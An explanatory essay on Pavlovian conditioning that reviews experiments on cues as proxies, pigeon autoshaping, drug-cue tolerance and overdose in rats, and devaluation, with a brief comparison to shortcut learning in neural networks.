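# Conditioned cues as learned proxies: how a signal comes to trigger responses meant for something else, and when it fails

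## What is a conditioned cue, and in what sense is it a proxy?

In classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a signal because of what has followed it in the past. A sound, light or smell that at first matters little to the animal regularly comes before something that does matter, such as food or pain. After some repetitions, and occasionally after only one, the animal reacts to the signal itself. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov came across the phenomenon around 1900 while studying the digestive glands of dogs.

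Pavlov (1927) describes the standard example in *Conditioned Reflexes*, a dog that salivates at the sound of a metronome. A small operation had moved the opening of one of the dog's salivary ducts to the outer skin, where an experimenter could measure the flow in drops. On several earlier occasions the dog had heard the metronome and then immediately received food. In silence it produced no saliva. When the metronome started, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops fell within 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. Food put straight into the mouth started the flow sooner, within 1 to 2 seconds.

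The event here is food in the mouth, called the unconditioned stimulus (US), which makes any dog salivate from birth. This salivation is the unconditioned response. The metronome is the cue, or conditioned stimulus (CS), and the conditioned response is whatever the dog does in response to the metronome because it has been paired with food. To measure the conditioned response separately, experimenters run test trials with the cue alone, because once food is in the mouth, they can't tell how much of the saliva is due to the metronome.

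Even the sight of food is a learned cue. Zitovich, a physiologist whose work Pavlov cites, took puppies from their mother and fed them only milk for a considerable time. The puppies did not salivate when they first saw bread and meat, and began to do so only after they had eaten these foods several times.

A stimulus that occurs close to the event does not always become a cue, because the order matters. In experiments by Krestovnikov, which Pavlov also reports, a dog smelled vanillin 5 to 10 seconds after acid had entered its mouth. After 427 such pairings, the smell still provoked no response. When another smell came before the acid, 20 pairings were enough. The stimulus needs to be neutral only in the sense that it did not provoke this particular response before training. Eroféeva turned even a strong electric current on the skin into a cue for food. The dog showed no defensive reaction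 to the current, turned its head to the feeding place, smacked its lips and salivated. This training failed when the current passed through skin directly over bone.

Repeated shocks can make an animal jumpy at any sudden noise, even if no noise has ever preceded a shock. The psychologist Robert Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, notes that researchers exclude such changes, called sensitisation and pseudoconditioning, from conditioning. They count a response as conditioned only if it depends on the relation between cue and event.

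### Pavlovian and instrumental training

In Pavlovian training, the event follows the cue whatever the animal does. In instrumental training, the event depends on what the animal does, as when a rat must press a lever to get a pellet. This difference limits what can explain a response. A rat may keep pressing a lever because pressing produces food, but that kind of explanation doesn't work for the dog's salivation, because the food comes whether or not the dog salivates.

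The two are harder to separate in the laboratory. A rat that has learned that a tone precedes food will put its head into the food tray while the tone is still sounding. The experimenter delivers the pellet whether or not the rat does this, but because the pellet reliably arrives soon afterward, the rat may have superstitiously learned that putting its head in produces food.

Harris, Andrew and Kwok (2013), in *Magazine approach during a signal for food depends on Pavlovian, not instrumental*, tested this possibility with an omission schedule, in which the response cancels the food. Sixteen rats received four cues, with food scheduled after one cue on every trial and after the others on a half, a quarter and an eighth of trials. If a rat entered the food tray during a cue, it got no pellet on that trial. After 28 days, the rats still entered the tray more often during each cue than in the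 period before it. For the cue with food scheduled on every trial, they obtained food on only 45 per cent of trials because their entries cancelled the rest. Entering the tray during a cue never earned them food, so earned food cannot explain why they kept doing it.

Earlier studies had found that rats on an omission schedule respond less than partners that receive the same sequence of cues and pellets without the penalty, which might mean that ordinary tray entries are partly instrumental after all. In further experiments, Harris and colleagues found no extra responding in the partners and attributed the difference to suppression under the omission schedule. They concluded that the entries are largely or entirely Pavlovian.

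### Signal and substitute

Pavlov had two ideas about what the metronome had become for the dog. One was that it had become a signal for food. Inborn reflexes are few, and most need close contact. A dog without its cerebral hemispheres eats only if food happens to touch its mouth or tongue, and can starve with food all around it. Pavlov observed that an intact dog salivates at the vessel that has held its food, at the person who brings the vessel, and even at the sound of that person's footsteps, so its mouth is already moist when the food arrives. Prey benefit even more from signals, because an animal that waited to defend itself until it felt a predator's teeth would not live long. Signals are also interchangeable. Which vessel or person triggers salivation depends entirely on which has accompanied feeding in that dog's life, so one inborn reflex can remain useful as the dog's surroundings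 change.

The other idea, stimulus substitution, is that the cue becomes a substitute for the event and so triggers the same response. Pavlov proposed a mechanism in which food excites a brain region, which he called a centre without claiming to know its exact location. While the centre is active, excitation from any other stimulus that reaches the animal flows towards it and forms a path. Repetition establishes this path, and the cue alone then excites the centre.

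His most vivid example comes from Krylov, a bacteriologist in Tashkent who had to inject dogs with morphine day after day. Morphine causes nausea, heavy salivation and vomiting, then deep sleep. After five or six days, the preparations for the injection produced all of these symptoms before any morphine had entered the body. In the most striking cases, the dogs showed the symptoms as soon as they saw the experimenter.

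Later writers have mostly remembered the substitution. In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), Rescorla complained that textbooks still described conditioning as the transfer of a response from one stimulus to another, a description he traced to the reflex tradition in which Pavlov worked. He argued that animals in fact learn relations among events. García-Hoz's *Signalization and Stimulus-Substitution in Pavlov's Theory of Conditioning* (2003) accepts this criticism of the textbooks but not Rescorla's view of Pavlov. García-Hoz reads signalling and substitution as compatible because they answer different questions. He borrows a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system does, and for what purpose, from how it does it. Signalling describes what conditioning does for an animal in its surroundings. Substitution describes how the brain does this, with the cue taking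 the event's place in exciting the event's centre.

Pavlov's lectures support García-Hoz's main point, since they introduce signalling and its use to the animal before they propose any mechanism. They support him less on the form of the response, because Pavlov claimed that the dog reacts to the metronome just as it reacts to the sight of food. García-Hoz allows that it was perhaps a mistake to assume that animals always respond to a signal as they respond to the thing signalled. The assumption does no harm with saliva, and he quotes the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in 1932 that saliva which helps an animal with food in its mouth helps it equally if it starts to flow a moment earlier. With other events, the useful preparation may look nothing like the reaction to the event itself, and we have to look at the evidence on the form of conditioned responses to see how often the two agree.

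The mechanism behind a response can also outlast its usefulness in a single animal. Past feedings formed the path in the dog's brain, but salivating is useful now only if food is coming. If the feedings stop, the dog can keep salivating at the cue for a time even though this no longer benefits it.

### The cue as a proxy, and how it fails

A proxy is a feature that guides behaviour in place of what matters, and it works only while the two occur together. A metronome that signals food has no food value itself. Pavlov pointed out that a smaller animal is harmed by a predator's teeth and claws, not by the sight or sound of it. An animal that flees at the sound survives because the sound and the danger go together in its surroundings, and nothing about the sound itself keeps them together.

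The usual measure of the correlation is contingency, or how much more likely the event is when the cue is present than when it is absent:

contingency = P(event | cue) − P(event | no cue)

If food comes in nine out of ten periods with the metronome and in one out of ten comparable periods without it, the contingency is 0.8. If food comes equally often with and without it, the contingency is zero, no matter how many times the metronome and food have occurred together.

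Behaviour that rests on a proxy can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The event stops following the cue. Pavlov sounded the metronome for the same dog for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, and withheld the food. The response shrank until only 3 drops came, after a delay of 13 seconds. This decline is extinction, and whatever saliva flowed on the way down prepared the dog for nothing. Twenty-three minutes later the metronome again drew 6 drops, after 5 seconds, so the dog had not simply lost what it had learned.
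- The event changes value. Certain operations, such as removal of the parathyroid glands, leave a dog unable to cope with the products of digested meat, which then poison it. Pavlov notes that such dogs eat meat the first time someone offers it and refuse it ever after. At that first meal the look and smell of meat predicted meat correctly, and meat had become harmful. Experimenters create a milder form of the problem on purpose when they make the event less wanted after training, a procedure known as devaluation, to see whether responses to the cue change too.
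- The event comes without its cue. A predator that makes no sound catches the animal that relies on hearing it. Such events also weaken the cue's hold on behaviour. Rescorla describes experiments in which rats received shocks during a tone and, in some groups, between tones as well. With the likelihood of shock during the tone held constant, a higher rate of shock at other times took the rats' fear of the tone from strong to negligible.
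- The response to the cue costs the animal the event. The rats of Harris and colleagues lost more than half of their pellets on one cue because they went to look for them too early.

Better knowledge of the correlation between cue and event would protect an animal against only some of these failures. The dog that ate the poisonous meat had made no prediction error, and the rats' cue would have led to food every time if they had kept their heads out of the tray.

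### Terms from machine learning

Artificial neural networks also learn from what occurs together. Rescorla pointed out that the delta rule, a learning rule then common in network models, is virtually identical to the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of conditioning he had helped devise. Both compare the actual outcome with the outcome predicted from all the stimuli present together, then use the error to adjust the strength of each stimulus.

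A feature, in this field, is any property of an input to which a system can respond, such as the colour of the background in a photograph. The training data are the examples from which the system learns. A network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn an input into an output. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting them. For each weight *w*, a computer works out how the error *L* would change if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

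new *w* = old *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Take the simplest network, whose output *y* is the sum of its features *xᵢ*, each multiplied by a weight *wᵢ*, and let the error be half the squared difference between *y* and the correct answer *t*. Each weight then changes by *η*(*t* − *y*)*xᵢ*, which is the delta rule. If a feature is absent (*xᵢ* = 0), its weight doesn't change. If it is present, its weight changes in proportion to the remaining error. The calculation is the same whether the feature is the one the designers care about or one that merely accompanies it in the training data. Researchers call a decision rule that relies on such an accompanying feature a shortcut.

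Other systems, called agents, learn by acting. An agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The test for both kinds of system is how they behave in situations unlike those in training, where features that used to occur together may no longer do so.

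Trained networks and agents may be misled by proxies in the same way as animals and for the same reasons, but this is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. An agent's reward depends on what it does, so its training is more like a rat learning to press a lever than a dog learning to respond to a metronome. A network has no inborn response that a cue could come to trigger. Many networks also stop learning once they are in use, and with fixed weights they cannot extinguish a response, however often the expected outcome fails to appear. The hypothesis would gain support if the conditions that determine which cue an animal learns about, such as how noticeable a cue is and what the animal already predicts, also determined which feature a network comes to use. It would lose support if networks relied on certain features for reasons that have no counterpart in animals.

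## Is the response to a cue a copy of the response to the event?

Stimulus substitution holds that a cue comes to replace the event, so an animal should do to the cue what it does to the event. Salivation is a weak test of this because a gland has few ways of responding, and a complicated movement is a better one. Pigeons eat and drink with the same neck and jaw muscles but use them differently. A pigeon eating grain makes short pecks, opens its beak according to the size of the seed, and lifts its head after each peck. When it drinks, it keeps its head down and opens and closes its nearly shut beak in a steady rhythm. If a light signals grain to one pigeon and water to another, substitution predicts that the first will make eating movements at the light and the second will make drinking movements.

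### Pigeons that peck at a light

Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, found a procedure that makes this test possible. They repeatedly lit a response key, a small disc that a pigeon can peck, and then gave the bird food whatever it did. The key was lit only briefly each time. At first the pigeons just became excited while the light was on, but then they began to move towards the key, and eventually they pecked it. Experimenters normally taught pigeons to peck a key by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a peck, a method called shaping. The procedure was named autoshaping because these pigeons started pecking without that training. Comparison groups showed that the pecking depended on food following the light.

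According to *The Control of Response Form* (LaMon, 1981), Brown and Jenkins at first attributed the pecking to accidental reward. A pigeon that happens to be looking at the key when food arrives might look at it more often, then step closer, and so on until it pecks. Harris and colleagues investigated a similar possibility in rats that went to the food tray too early. In *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers*, Jenkins and Moore (1973) addressed the problem by examining the form of the peck. Substitution would explain why a pigeon might peck one way for grain and another way for water, whereas accidental reward offers no obvious reason for a difference.

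Jenkins and Moore photographed the responses at high speed, recorded how hard the birds hit the key, and had judges rate the movements from film and videotape. In the first of their five experiments, hungry pigeons whose key signalled grain pecked at it as they would at grain, and thirsty pigeons whose key signalled water made drinking-like movements at it. The judges relied mostly on speed and duration, taking sharp, vigorous pecks for eating and slower, longer contacts for drinking.

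The second and third experiments gave evidence against explaining this result by hunger or thirst alone, with a hungry pigeon pecking at everything as though it were food and a thirsty one treating everything as water. Changing which need was stronger did not immediately change the form of the response, and in birds that were both hungry and thirsty, the form depended on whether they were getting grain or water. In the last two experiments, pigeons that were both hungry and thirsty saw two cues in random order, one signalling food and the other water. Most made eating movements at the food cue and drinking movements at the water cue. Their bodily state was the same for both cues, so the difference must have come from what each cue had signalled.

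The pigeons also went to the light and acted on it, which Pavlov's account of a reflex does not describe very well. A dog can salivate at a metronome without going near it. LaMon reports that Jenkins and Moore therefore suggested that "object substitution" might be a better name. On this view, the lit key takes the place of the grain or water as an object, and the pigeon acts on the key with the movement it would normally use on the grain or water.

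### How close is the copy?

LaMon doubted that the evidence could show the movements were the same. The judges had rated whole movements lasting a few hundred milliseconds, so no one could tell which features they had relied on. The force recordings separated food pecks from water pecks only roughly, and no one had measured real eating and drinking in the same birds. LaMon and Zeigler (1988) did so in *Control of pecking response form in the pigeon*, using ten pigeons, five hungry and five thirsty. They mounted the key in the floor and first put seeds or drops of water on it, so the birds ate or drank from the key. Then they lit the key for 6 seconds at a time before giving access to food or water elsewhere in the chamber. A sensor under the key measured force, and each contact triggered a camera that photographed the bird's head.

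| Average | Eating | Pecking a key that signals food | Drinking | Pecking a key that signals water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the beak | about 5.5 mm | about 5.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Duration of contact | about 9 ms | about 9 ms | nearly twice as long | about 9 ms |
| Opening of the eyelids | under 2 mm | under 2 mm | 5 mm | 3 mm |

The beak opening matched almost perfectly, and it was the only measure that reliably distinguished both eating from drinking, and key pecks for food from key pecks for water. But the birds hit the key much harder than they ever hit seeds or water, with an average force of 88.5 grams when the key signalled food. A pigeon slows its head just before it takes a seed, and the contact can be lighter than 1 gram. LaMon and Zeigler describe the eating peck as a controlled grasp and the key peck as a strike. They glued a large seed to the middle of the key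 to find out whether the birds hit it so hard because there was nothing to grasp. The pigeons pecked at the seed just as hard, failed to dislodge it, and within several trials were pecking around it.

When pecking for water, many birds also began with one or more hard, brief pecks, the beak almost closed, before starting the rhythmic beak movements of drinking. No part of normal drinking resembles that hard peck. LaMon and Zeigler suggested that the extra force might belong to an exploratory reaction to a conspicuous object rather than to eating or drinking.

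The beak opening, however, copied the response to food in surprising detail. LaMon had already found that when he rewarded pigeons with larger seeds, they opened their beaks wider at the key, in proportion to the change in seed size. The key looked the same, so the width of the opening depended on what the birds had recently eaten.

### Food and water straight into the beak

Substitution makes a stricter prediction when the event provokes only part of the normal feeding sequence, because the cue should then provoke only that part. Woodruff and Williams tested this in 1976 by lighting a key and then putting water directly into the mouths of adult pigeons. Woodruff and Starr (1978) write in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* that the water made the birds swallow and move their beaks. The birds did the same at the lit key, but they also approached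 it, bowed to it and pushed their beaks against it, as if it were a pool or a droplet.

Woodruff and Starr used newly hatched chicks to rule out one way that substitution could still explain this. Adult pigeons have seen water and drunk it thousands of times, so the light might have replaced the sight of water and triggered the movements that normally follow it. Woodruff and Starr fed the chicks by hand, in the dark, so that the chicks never walked up to food or water and took it. Training began on the third or fourth day after hatching. A key lit up for 6 seconds, then the experimenter lifted the chick out of the box, held it under a bulb of the same colour and put food, water or sand into its beak. An omission schedule like that of Harris and colleagues ensured that contact with the key was never rewarded with food or water.

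All three substances made the chicks swallow and fidget slightly, but their behaviour at the key depended on the substance. The four chicks that received food pecked at their cue 137 times and made drinking movements at it 3 times. They also scratched vigorously at the floor beneath it, as chickens do when they feed. The four that received water made 142 drinking movements and 5 pecks. The four that received sand never approached the key that signalled it. When food came at random, unrelated to the light, the chicks never touched the key. Of the three surviving chicks that received water at random, two responded, but only briefly.

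The result for water is a little less secure than the one for food. The chicks trained with water became weak, so the experimenters put a dish of dry mash in their home boxes, and the chicks soon learned to peck at it. They began to respond to the key only after that. But they made drinking movements at the key, and pecking at mash had given them no practice in drinking. The observer who classified the movements also delivered the food and water, so knew what to expect, although a second observer who watched some sessions on closed-circuit television agreed almost completely.

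The chicks' pecks could not be copies of their response to food in the beak, because that response contained no pecking. Woodruff and Starr proposed that food in the beak activates an inborn pattern of feeding movements, and that a visible cue that has regularly preceded the food comes to trigger and direct that pattern. They call this learned release. They say sand does not have this effect because its feel in the mouth does not identify it as food or water. Chicks may learn to recognise real food in a similar way, since they peck at small objects soon after hatching and discover which ones feel like food in the beak.

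If the pattern were a fixed unit, however, a bird should perform either the whole eating pattern or the whole drinking pattern, never a mixture. LaMon and Zeigler tested this on eight of their pigeons by making them both hungry and thirsty and following the same key with food on half the trials and water on the other half. The average beak opening had begun at 5.7 millimetres in birds trained with food and 0.3 in birds trained with water. After several mixed sessions, the averages were 2.5 and 2.1. Many pecks had openings of 1 to 3 millimetres, which had been rare or absent when only one reward was available, so the birds were not simply alternating between wide and narrow pecks. The type of contact changed differently, with birds producing short pecks and long contacts in varying proportions but no gradual shift from one to the other. LaMon and Zeigler concluded that a pigeon assembles the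 response from separate movements of head, beak and eyelids, and that each may have its own causes.

### One event, many responses

In the experiments so far, the cue was nearly always a small light that a bird could peck. Timberlake and Grant (1975) used a live rat, restrained on a platform that carried it into the chamber shortly before food arrived. If this cue had become a substitute for food, the rat being tested should have tried to eat it. Instead, it approached, sniffed and touched the restrained rat, as rats do in social encounters, and it did so more than when the restrained rat's arrival was unrelated to food. A wooden block that signalled food attracted little contact.

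Simple substitution does not explain why pairing the visiting rat with food increased behaviour other than eating. The social behaviour itself came from the cue, which was arguably never neutral, because rats sniff and touch each other without any training. Woodruff and Starr likewise read the result as a mixture of responses in which both the cue and the event play a part.

Ordinary laboratory cues for the same event also produce different responses. Holland (1977) trained rats with lights and tones that preceded food. The rats tended to rear up on their hind legs when a light came on and to jerk their heads when a tone sounded. Rats make both movements at such stimuli before any training, and pairing the stimuli with food made the movements more frequent. Later in either cue, as the time for food approached, the rats turned to the food tray.

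Rescorla found a similar contrast in pigeons. The same birds received food after a lit key and after a tone, and they pecked during the light but only became more active during the tone. To test whether they had learned less about the tone, Rescorla added two new key lights, one presented before the original light and the other before the tone. The pigeons came to peck both, so the tone must have become associated with food even though it had never made them peck. A supporter of substitution can fairly answer that when a sound fills the whole chamber, there is nothing to peck at, but this means that the surroundings must supply part of the response.

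Shock is harder for the theory to explain, because the response to the signal can differ from the response to the shock, or even be its opposite. A shock makes a rat suddenly more active, but a tone that signals the shock makes it much less active, to the point of immobility. Rescorla adds that when the signal is a small prod fixed in one place, rats instead try to cover the prod with whatever material is lying around.

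### Drugs, tolerance and overdose

Drug cues often provoke the opposite of the drug's effect. Morphine dulls pain, but Siegel found in 1975 that rats that had repeatedly received morphine in one setting became more sensitive to pain there when injected with only salt water. But Krylov's dogs vomited, as morphine itself makes dogs do, while an injection was still being prepared. A theory of the conditioned response therefore has to explain why cues for a single drug can trigger responses that resemble some of its effects and oppose others.

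The opposing responses help to explain tolerance, the loss of a drug's effect with repeated use. Suppose a dose of heroin slows breathing by 10 units on some invented scale. The body corrects for this, but at first only after the drug has taken effect. The same syringe, room and preparations come before every dose, so with repetition they start to trigger a correction in advance. If this early correction amounts to 6 units, the same dose slows breathing by only 4, and a user who wants the original effect must take a dose worth 16 units to get back to 10. If the user then takes this larger dose somewhere without the usual cues, the early correction does not come and breathing slows by the full 16 units, which can be fatal even if the user survived the same dose at home.

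In *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, Siegel and colleagues (1982) tested this prediction in rats. They gave some rats increasing doses of heroin in one room and, on alternate days, injections of a sugar solution in another. Control rats received only the sugar solution. Then every rat received a large dose of heroin. The rats that had received heroin before got this dose either in the room where they usually received the drug or in the other one.

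| Group | Rats that died |
|---|---|
| No earlier heroin | 96.4% |
| Earlier heroin, tested in the room without heroin cues | 64.3% |
| Earlier heroin, tested in the usual heroin room | 32.4% |

The two groups with earlier heroin had the same drug history, but the death rate was twice as high among the rats tested in the room where they had never received heroin. Novelty is an unlikely explanation, because the rats knew both rooms. The rats tested in the more dangerous room still survived more often than the controls, so part of the protection did not depend on the room. Repeated exposure may have changed their bodies in ways that need no cue, or handling and the needle, which were the same in both rooms, may have triggered some of the correction.

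Eikelboom and Stewart (1982), in *Conditioning of Drug-Induced Physiological Responses*, defended substitution against this apparent counterevidence from drugs by arguing that researchers had misidentified the unconditioned response. In their view, only a reaction that the central nervous system produces should count as one. A heated room with a thermostat shows the difference. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat turns the heating up. The cooling is done to the system, and the extra heating is the system's response. If someone instead warms the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat turns the heating down, and the room cools as a result of the system's own response.

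Some drugs act directly on an organ rather than through the nervous system. The nervous system senses the disturbance and corrects it, and this correction is the true unconditioned response. A cue that triggers the correction is therefore copying the response, although it appears to oppose the drug. Other drugs act on the nervous system's input, so that the nervous system itself produces the visible effect. In that case the cue should cause a change in the same direction as the drug. The vomiting of Krylov's dogs fits this prediction, since the brain organises vomiting once it detects the drug.

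This reply predicts the direction of the conditioned response from where the drug acts, so it does more than rename the responses. But researchers must know where the drug acts beforehand. Morphine acts at many sites in the nervous system, and if researchers decide which effects were "true" responses only after seeing what the cue does, the theory can fit any result. The reply also doesn't explain the behavioural evidence. Covering a prod is not a way of correcting for a shock, and food placed in a chick's beak did not make the chick peck.

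### What the event and the cue each contribute

The evidence fits a weaker version of Pavlov's idea, in which the event selects a system of behaviour and the cue's own properties help to select the act. A system is a set of related actions that a species uses for one purpose, such as searching for, approaching, handling and swallowing food. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) reached a similar view from pigeons that received food at short, regular intervals. They attributed the birds' odd habits to parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, brought out by the frequent food and the stimuli around them.

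This account explains both the resemblances and the differences. Grain and water activate different systems in a pigeon, so it opens its beak widely at a cue for grain and barely at a cue for water. The bird pecks at a lit key but moves about when it hears a diffuse tone, because the tone gives it nothing to peck at. A chick that has only ever swallowed what someone put into its beak can still peck, because pecking already belongs to its feeding system. Fear can make a rat freeze at a sound but cover a prod, because it can't cover a sound. Drug cues act on the systems that regulate the body, and can start a correction before the drug arrives.

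The account needs a good description of how a species normally feeds, drinks and defends itself, and this must be obtained before the conditioning experiment. Otherwise almost any response to a food cue could count as part of feeding. The account also leaves open whether a cue activates the feeding system directly or by calling up a memory of the particular food it signalled. Experimenters can investigate this by devaluing that food after training.

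## Does the cue call up a response, or the event itself?

A dog that salivates at a metronome may have learned to do so in either of two ways. In response-based learning, the metronome triggers salivation directly. Food strengthens this link during training, but the dog stores nothing about the food. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* (2017) describes this kind of learner as registering only how to respond when a particular stimulus is present. In event-based learning, the metronome revives some of the brain activity that the food itself would cause, and this representation of the food makes the dog salivate. Psychologists usually call these two kinds stimulus–response and stimulus–stimulus learning. Pavlov's stimulus substitution is event-based, because the cue comes to excite the same centre as the food.

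The dog's behavior during training cannot show which kind of learning has taken place. The food's value stays the same throughout, so the dog salivates in the same way and at the same time whether the cue triggers salivation directly or revives a representation of the food. The form of the response doesn't help much either. When a thirsty pigeon makes drinking movements at a lit key, the light may be reviving a representation of water or triggering the movements directly. The two accounts lead to different predictions only if the event's value changes while the cue is absent.

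### Changing the value of the event

Devaluation can separate the two accounts. The experimenter makes the food less desirable without presenting the cue, then presents the cue alone. If the cue triggers the response directly, the animal should respond as strongly as before, because the link between cue and response hasn't changed. If the cue revives a representation of the food, the animal should respond less from the first presentation.

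The final test of whether a cue calls up the food itself has to be run without the food. In 1939, Zener and McCurdy trained hungry dogs with two cues, each followed by biscuits of a different flavour, then let them eat their fill of one flavour. The dogs responded much less energetically to the cue for that flavour. But Zener and McCurdy kept delivering biscuits during the test, so the dogs may have learned only then that the cue led to something they no longer wanted.

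Holland and Rescorla avoided this problem in 1975. They trained rats with a tone that preceded food pellets, then devalued the pellets by either letting the rats eat them until full or following them with high-speed rotation, which caused motion sickness. When the tone sounded again without food, both groups responded less than their comparison groups. The comparison group for rotation had received the same food and rotation at separate times, so rotation alone could not explain the difference. In other rats, the tone had been paired with another cue for food instead of with food itself. Neither treatment reduced these rats' response to the tone, so the treatments had not simply made the rats sluggish.

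The reduction was modest, as is typical of these experiments. In most of a dozen later ones from Holland's laboratory, the rats ate almost none of the devalued food but still spent considerable time with their heads in the food cup when its cue came on. The cue might trigger this remaining behaviour directly, without calling up the food. The devaluation might also have been incomplete, since Colwill and Rescorla found that its effect depends on how closely the way food is delivered during devaluation resembles the way it was delivered during training.

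A defender of response-based learning can explain even the reduction without assuming that the rat represents the food. Miller did so in 1935 for rats that received a shock in a place where they had eaten. On his account, a cue for food triggers fragments of eating, such as slight chewing, and the rat feels itself chew. The shock then links this feeling to leaping or freezing. When the cue later makes the rat chew slightly, the feeling triggers leaping or freezing, which interferes with running to the food.

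Kerfoot and colleagues obtained a result in 2007 that this explanation cannot account for. In a single session, they sounded a tone and put sugar solution directly into rats' mouths. Rats lick and stick out their tongues at pleasant tastes and gape at unpleasant ones. One group later received the sugar without the tone, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Another group received the sugar and the injection on separate days. In the test, the tone came with plain water. The rats that had been made sick after the sugar gaped, while the others licked and stuck out their tongues. The rats that gaped had never done so at the tone or the sugar before, because the sugar had still been pleasant every time they tasted it, so their gaping could not be an old response transferred to the tone. It was, however, the right response to sugar that now disgusted them.

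### An aversion to an absent food

If a cue can revive the taste of a food, then making an animal sick during the cue should put it off the food, even if no food is present. Holland tested this in 1981 by teaching rats that two sounds preceded two kinds of sucrose that differed only in flavour, for example a tone before wintergreen and a noise before peppermint. He then played one of the sounds without food and injected the rats with lithium chloride to make them sick. Afterwards the rats showed a mild aversion to the flavour that sound had signalled. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) concludes that the sound must have revived a perceptual representation of the sucrose, because the sucrose and the drug had never occurred together.

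*Impaired Reality Testing in Mice Lacking Phospholipase Cβ1* (2016) reported a similar result in mice. Over three days, the mice learned that one odour predicted sugar pellets. They then received lithium chloride a minute and a half before smelling that odour without pellets. Control mice received the drug before a different odour that had not predicted sugar. The researchers measured aversion as the fraction by which a mouse's pellet intake fell, so a mouse that went from 40 pellets to 10 would score 0.75. Both normal and mutant mice formed an aversion to the pellets compared with their controls. The drug had made the controls just as sick, so sickness alone does not explain the aversion.

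The effect depends strongly on the amount of training. Holland found it after 16 to 24 pairings of sound and food, but not after 40 or more. Devaluing the food still reduced the rats' response to the cue after as many as 160 pairings, so they still knew something about the food. In 2008, Holland, Lasseter and Agarwal trained the same rats with two cues, pairing one with sucrose 16 times and the other 112 times. Only the cue paired 16 times made the rats move their mouths as if tasting something pleasant, or gape once the sucrose had been devalued.

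| Test | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Does sickness during the cue create an aversion to the absent food? | Yes (16–24 pairings) | No (40 or more) |
| Do rats respond to the cue as if they were tasting the food? | Yes (16 pairings) | No (112 pairings) |
| Does devaluing the food reduce visits to the food cup? | Yes (16 pairings) | Yes (112 pairings) |

In 1967, the physiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed a distinction that fits this pattern. A cue might produce something like a hallucination, activating the brain's sensory units as though the food were present, or only an image, which carries information about the food without the experience of tasting it. A cue seems to evoke the taste when it is new and, after heavy training, to evoke knowledge of which food is coming and whether it is worth having.

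### The salt lever

Salt can be used to raise an event's value, the opposite of devaluation, because a very salty fluid that normally disgusts a rat becomes pleasant when its body is short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to change an event's value in a way the rats had never experienced.

Twelve rats had small tubes that carried fluid into their mouths. A metal lever entered the chamber with a sound, followed by a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

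After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. Laboratory rats normally get enough salt, so this state was new to them. The next day, the levers appeared without any fluid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made all levers attractive. Robinson and Berridge allow that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

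Later that day, the rats tasted the salt solution again and mostly reacted to it as pleasant. A few days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less. They had not tasted the strong solution since, so their most recent experience of it was a good one. Both changes in their behaviour followed the state of their bodies and went against their memory of the taste.

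### Why a stored value is not enough

A cue might be linked to neither a response nor a representation of the event, but to a stored value, a single number for how good or bad its consequences have been. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call this model-free learning, because the animal keeps no model of what the consequences were. In a simple version, the value *V* moves a fixed fraction *α* of the way towards the value *r* of each new outcome:

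new *V* = old *V* + *α*(*r* − old *V*)

Let *α* be 0.1 and let a squirt of salt be worth −1. After 50 pairings, the lever's value, *V*, has fallen from 0 to about −0.99. The injections change what the next taste of salt would be worth, but they leave *V* at −0.99, so the rat should still avoid the lever. Even if salt were now worth +1 and followed the lever again, it would take seven more pairings for *V* to rise above zero. No salt came in the test, so *V* could only move closer to zero, not become positive.

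The bodily state might instead act on the stored number at the moment the lever appears. Robinson and Berridge describe their result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). If we leave out the value of anything that happens later, a cue's present attraction is roughly

attraction = *r* + log *κ*

where *r* is now the value learned in the past and *κ* stands for the state of the brain and body. In the training state *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which leaves the learned value unchanged. If sodium shortage raised *κ* to 10, whose natural logarithm is about 2.3, a learned value of −1 would become an attraction of 1.3. But adding 2.3 to every cue would also make the third lever attractive and increase the attraction of the sugar lever, and neither happened. The increase has to apply to the salt lever alone, so the rat must have stored what that lever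 signals.

Dayan and Berridge also conclude that the lever must predict the identity of the event, its saltiness, and that the brain must then work out what saltiness is worth in the present state of the body. They regard stimulus substitution as one of the simplest ways to do this. If the lever revives some of the activity that salt causes in the brain's taste regions, the circuits that evaluate real salt can evaluate the revived taste too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) provides recordings relevant to such circuits. Salt on the tongue normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, which take part in motivation and reward learning, below its resting level. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen for sucrose. These rats were tasting actual salt, however, so the recordings do not show what a cue for salt would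 do.

An animal's approach to a cue can reflect the outcome's new value at once, while its choice of action may still depend on remembered values. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium often failed to perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while in that state.

### A model of substitution in the cortex

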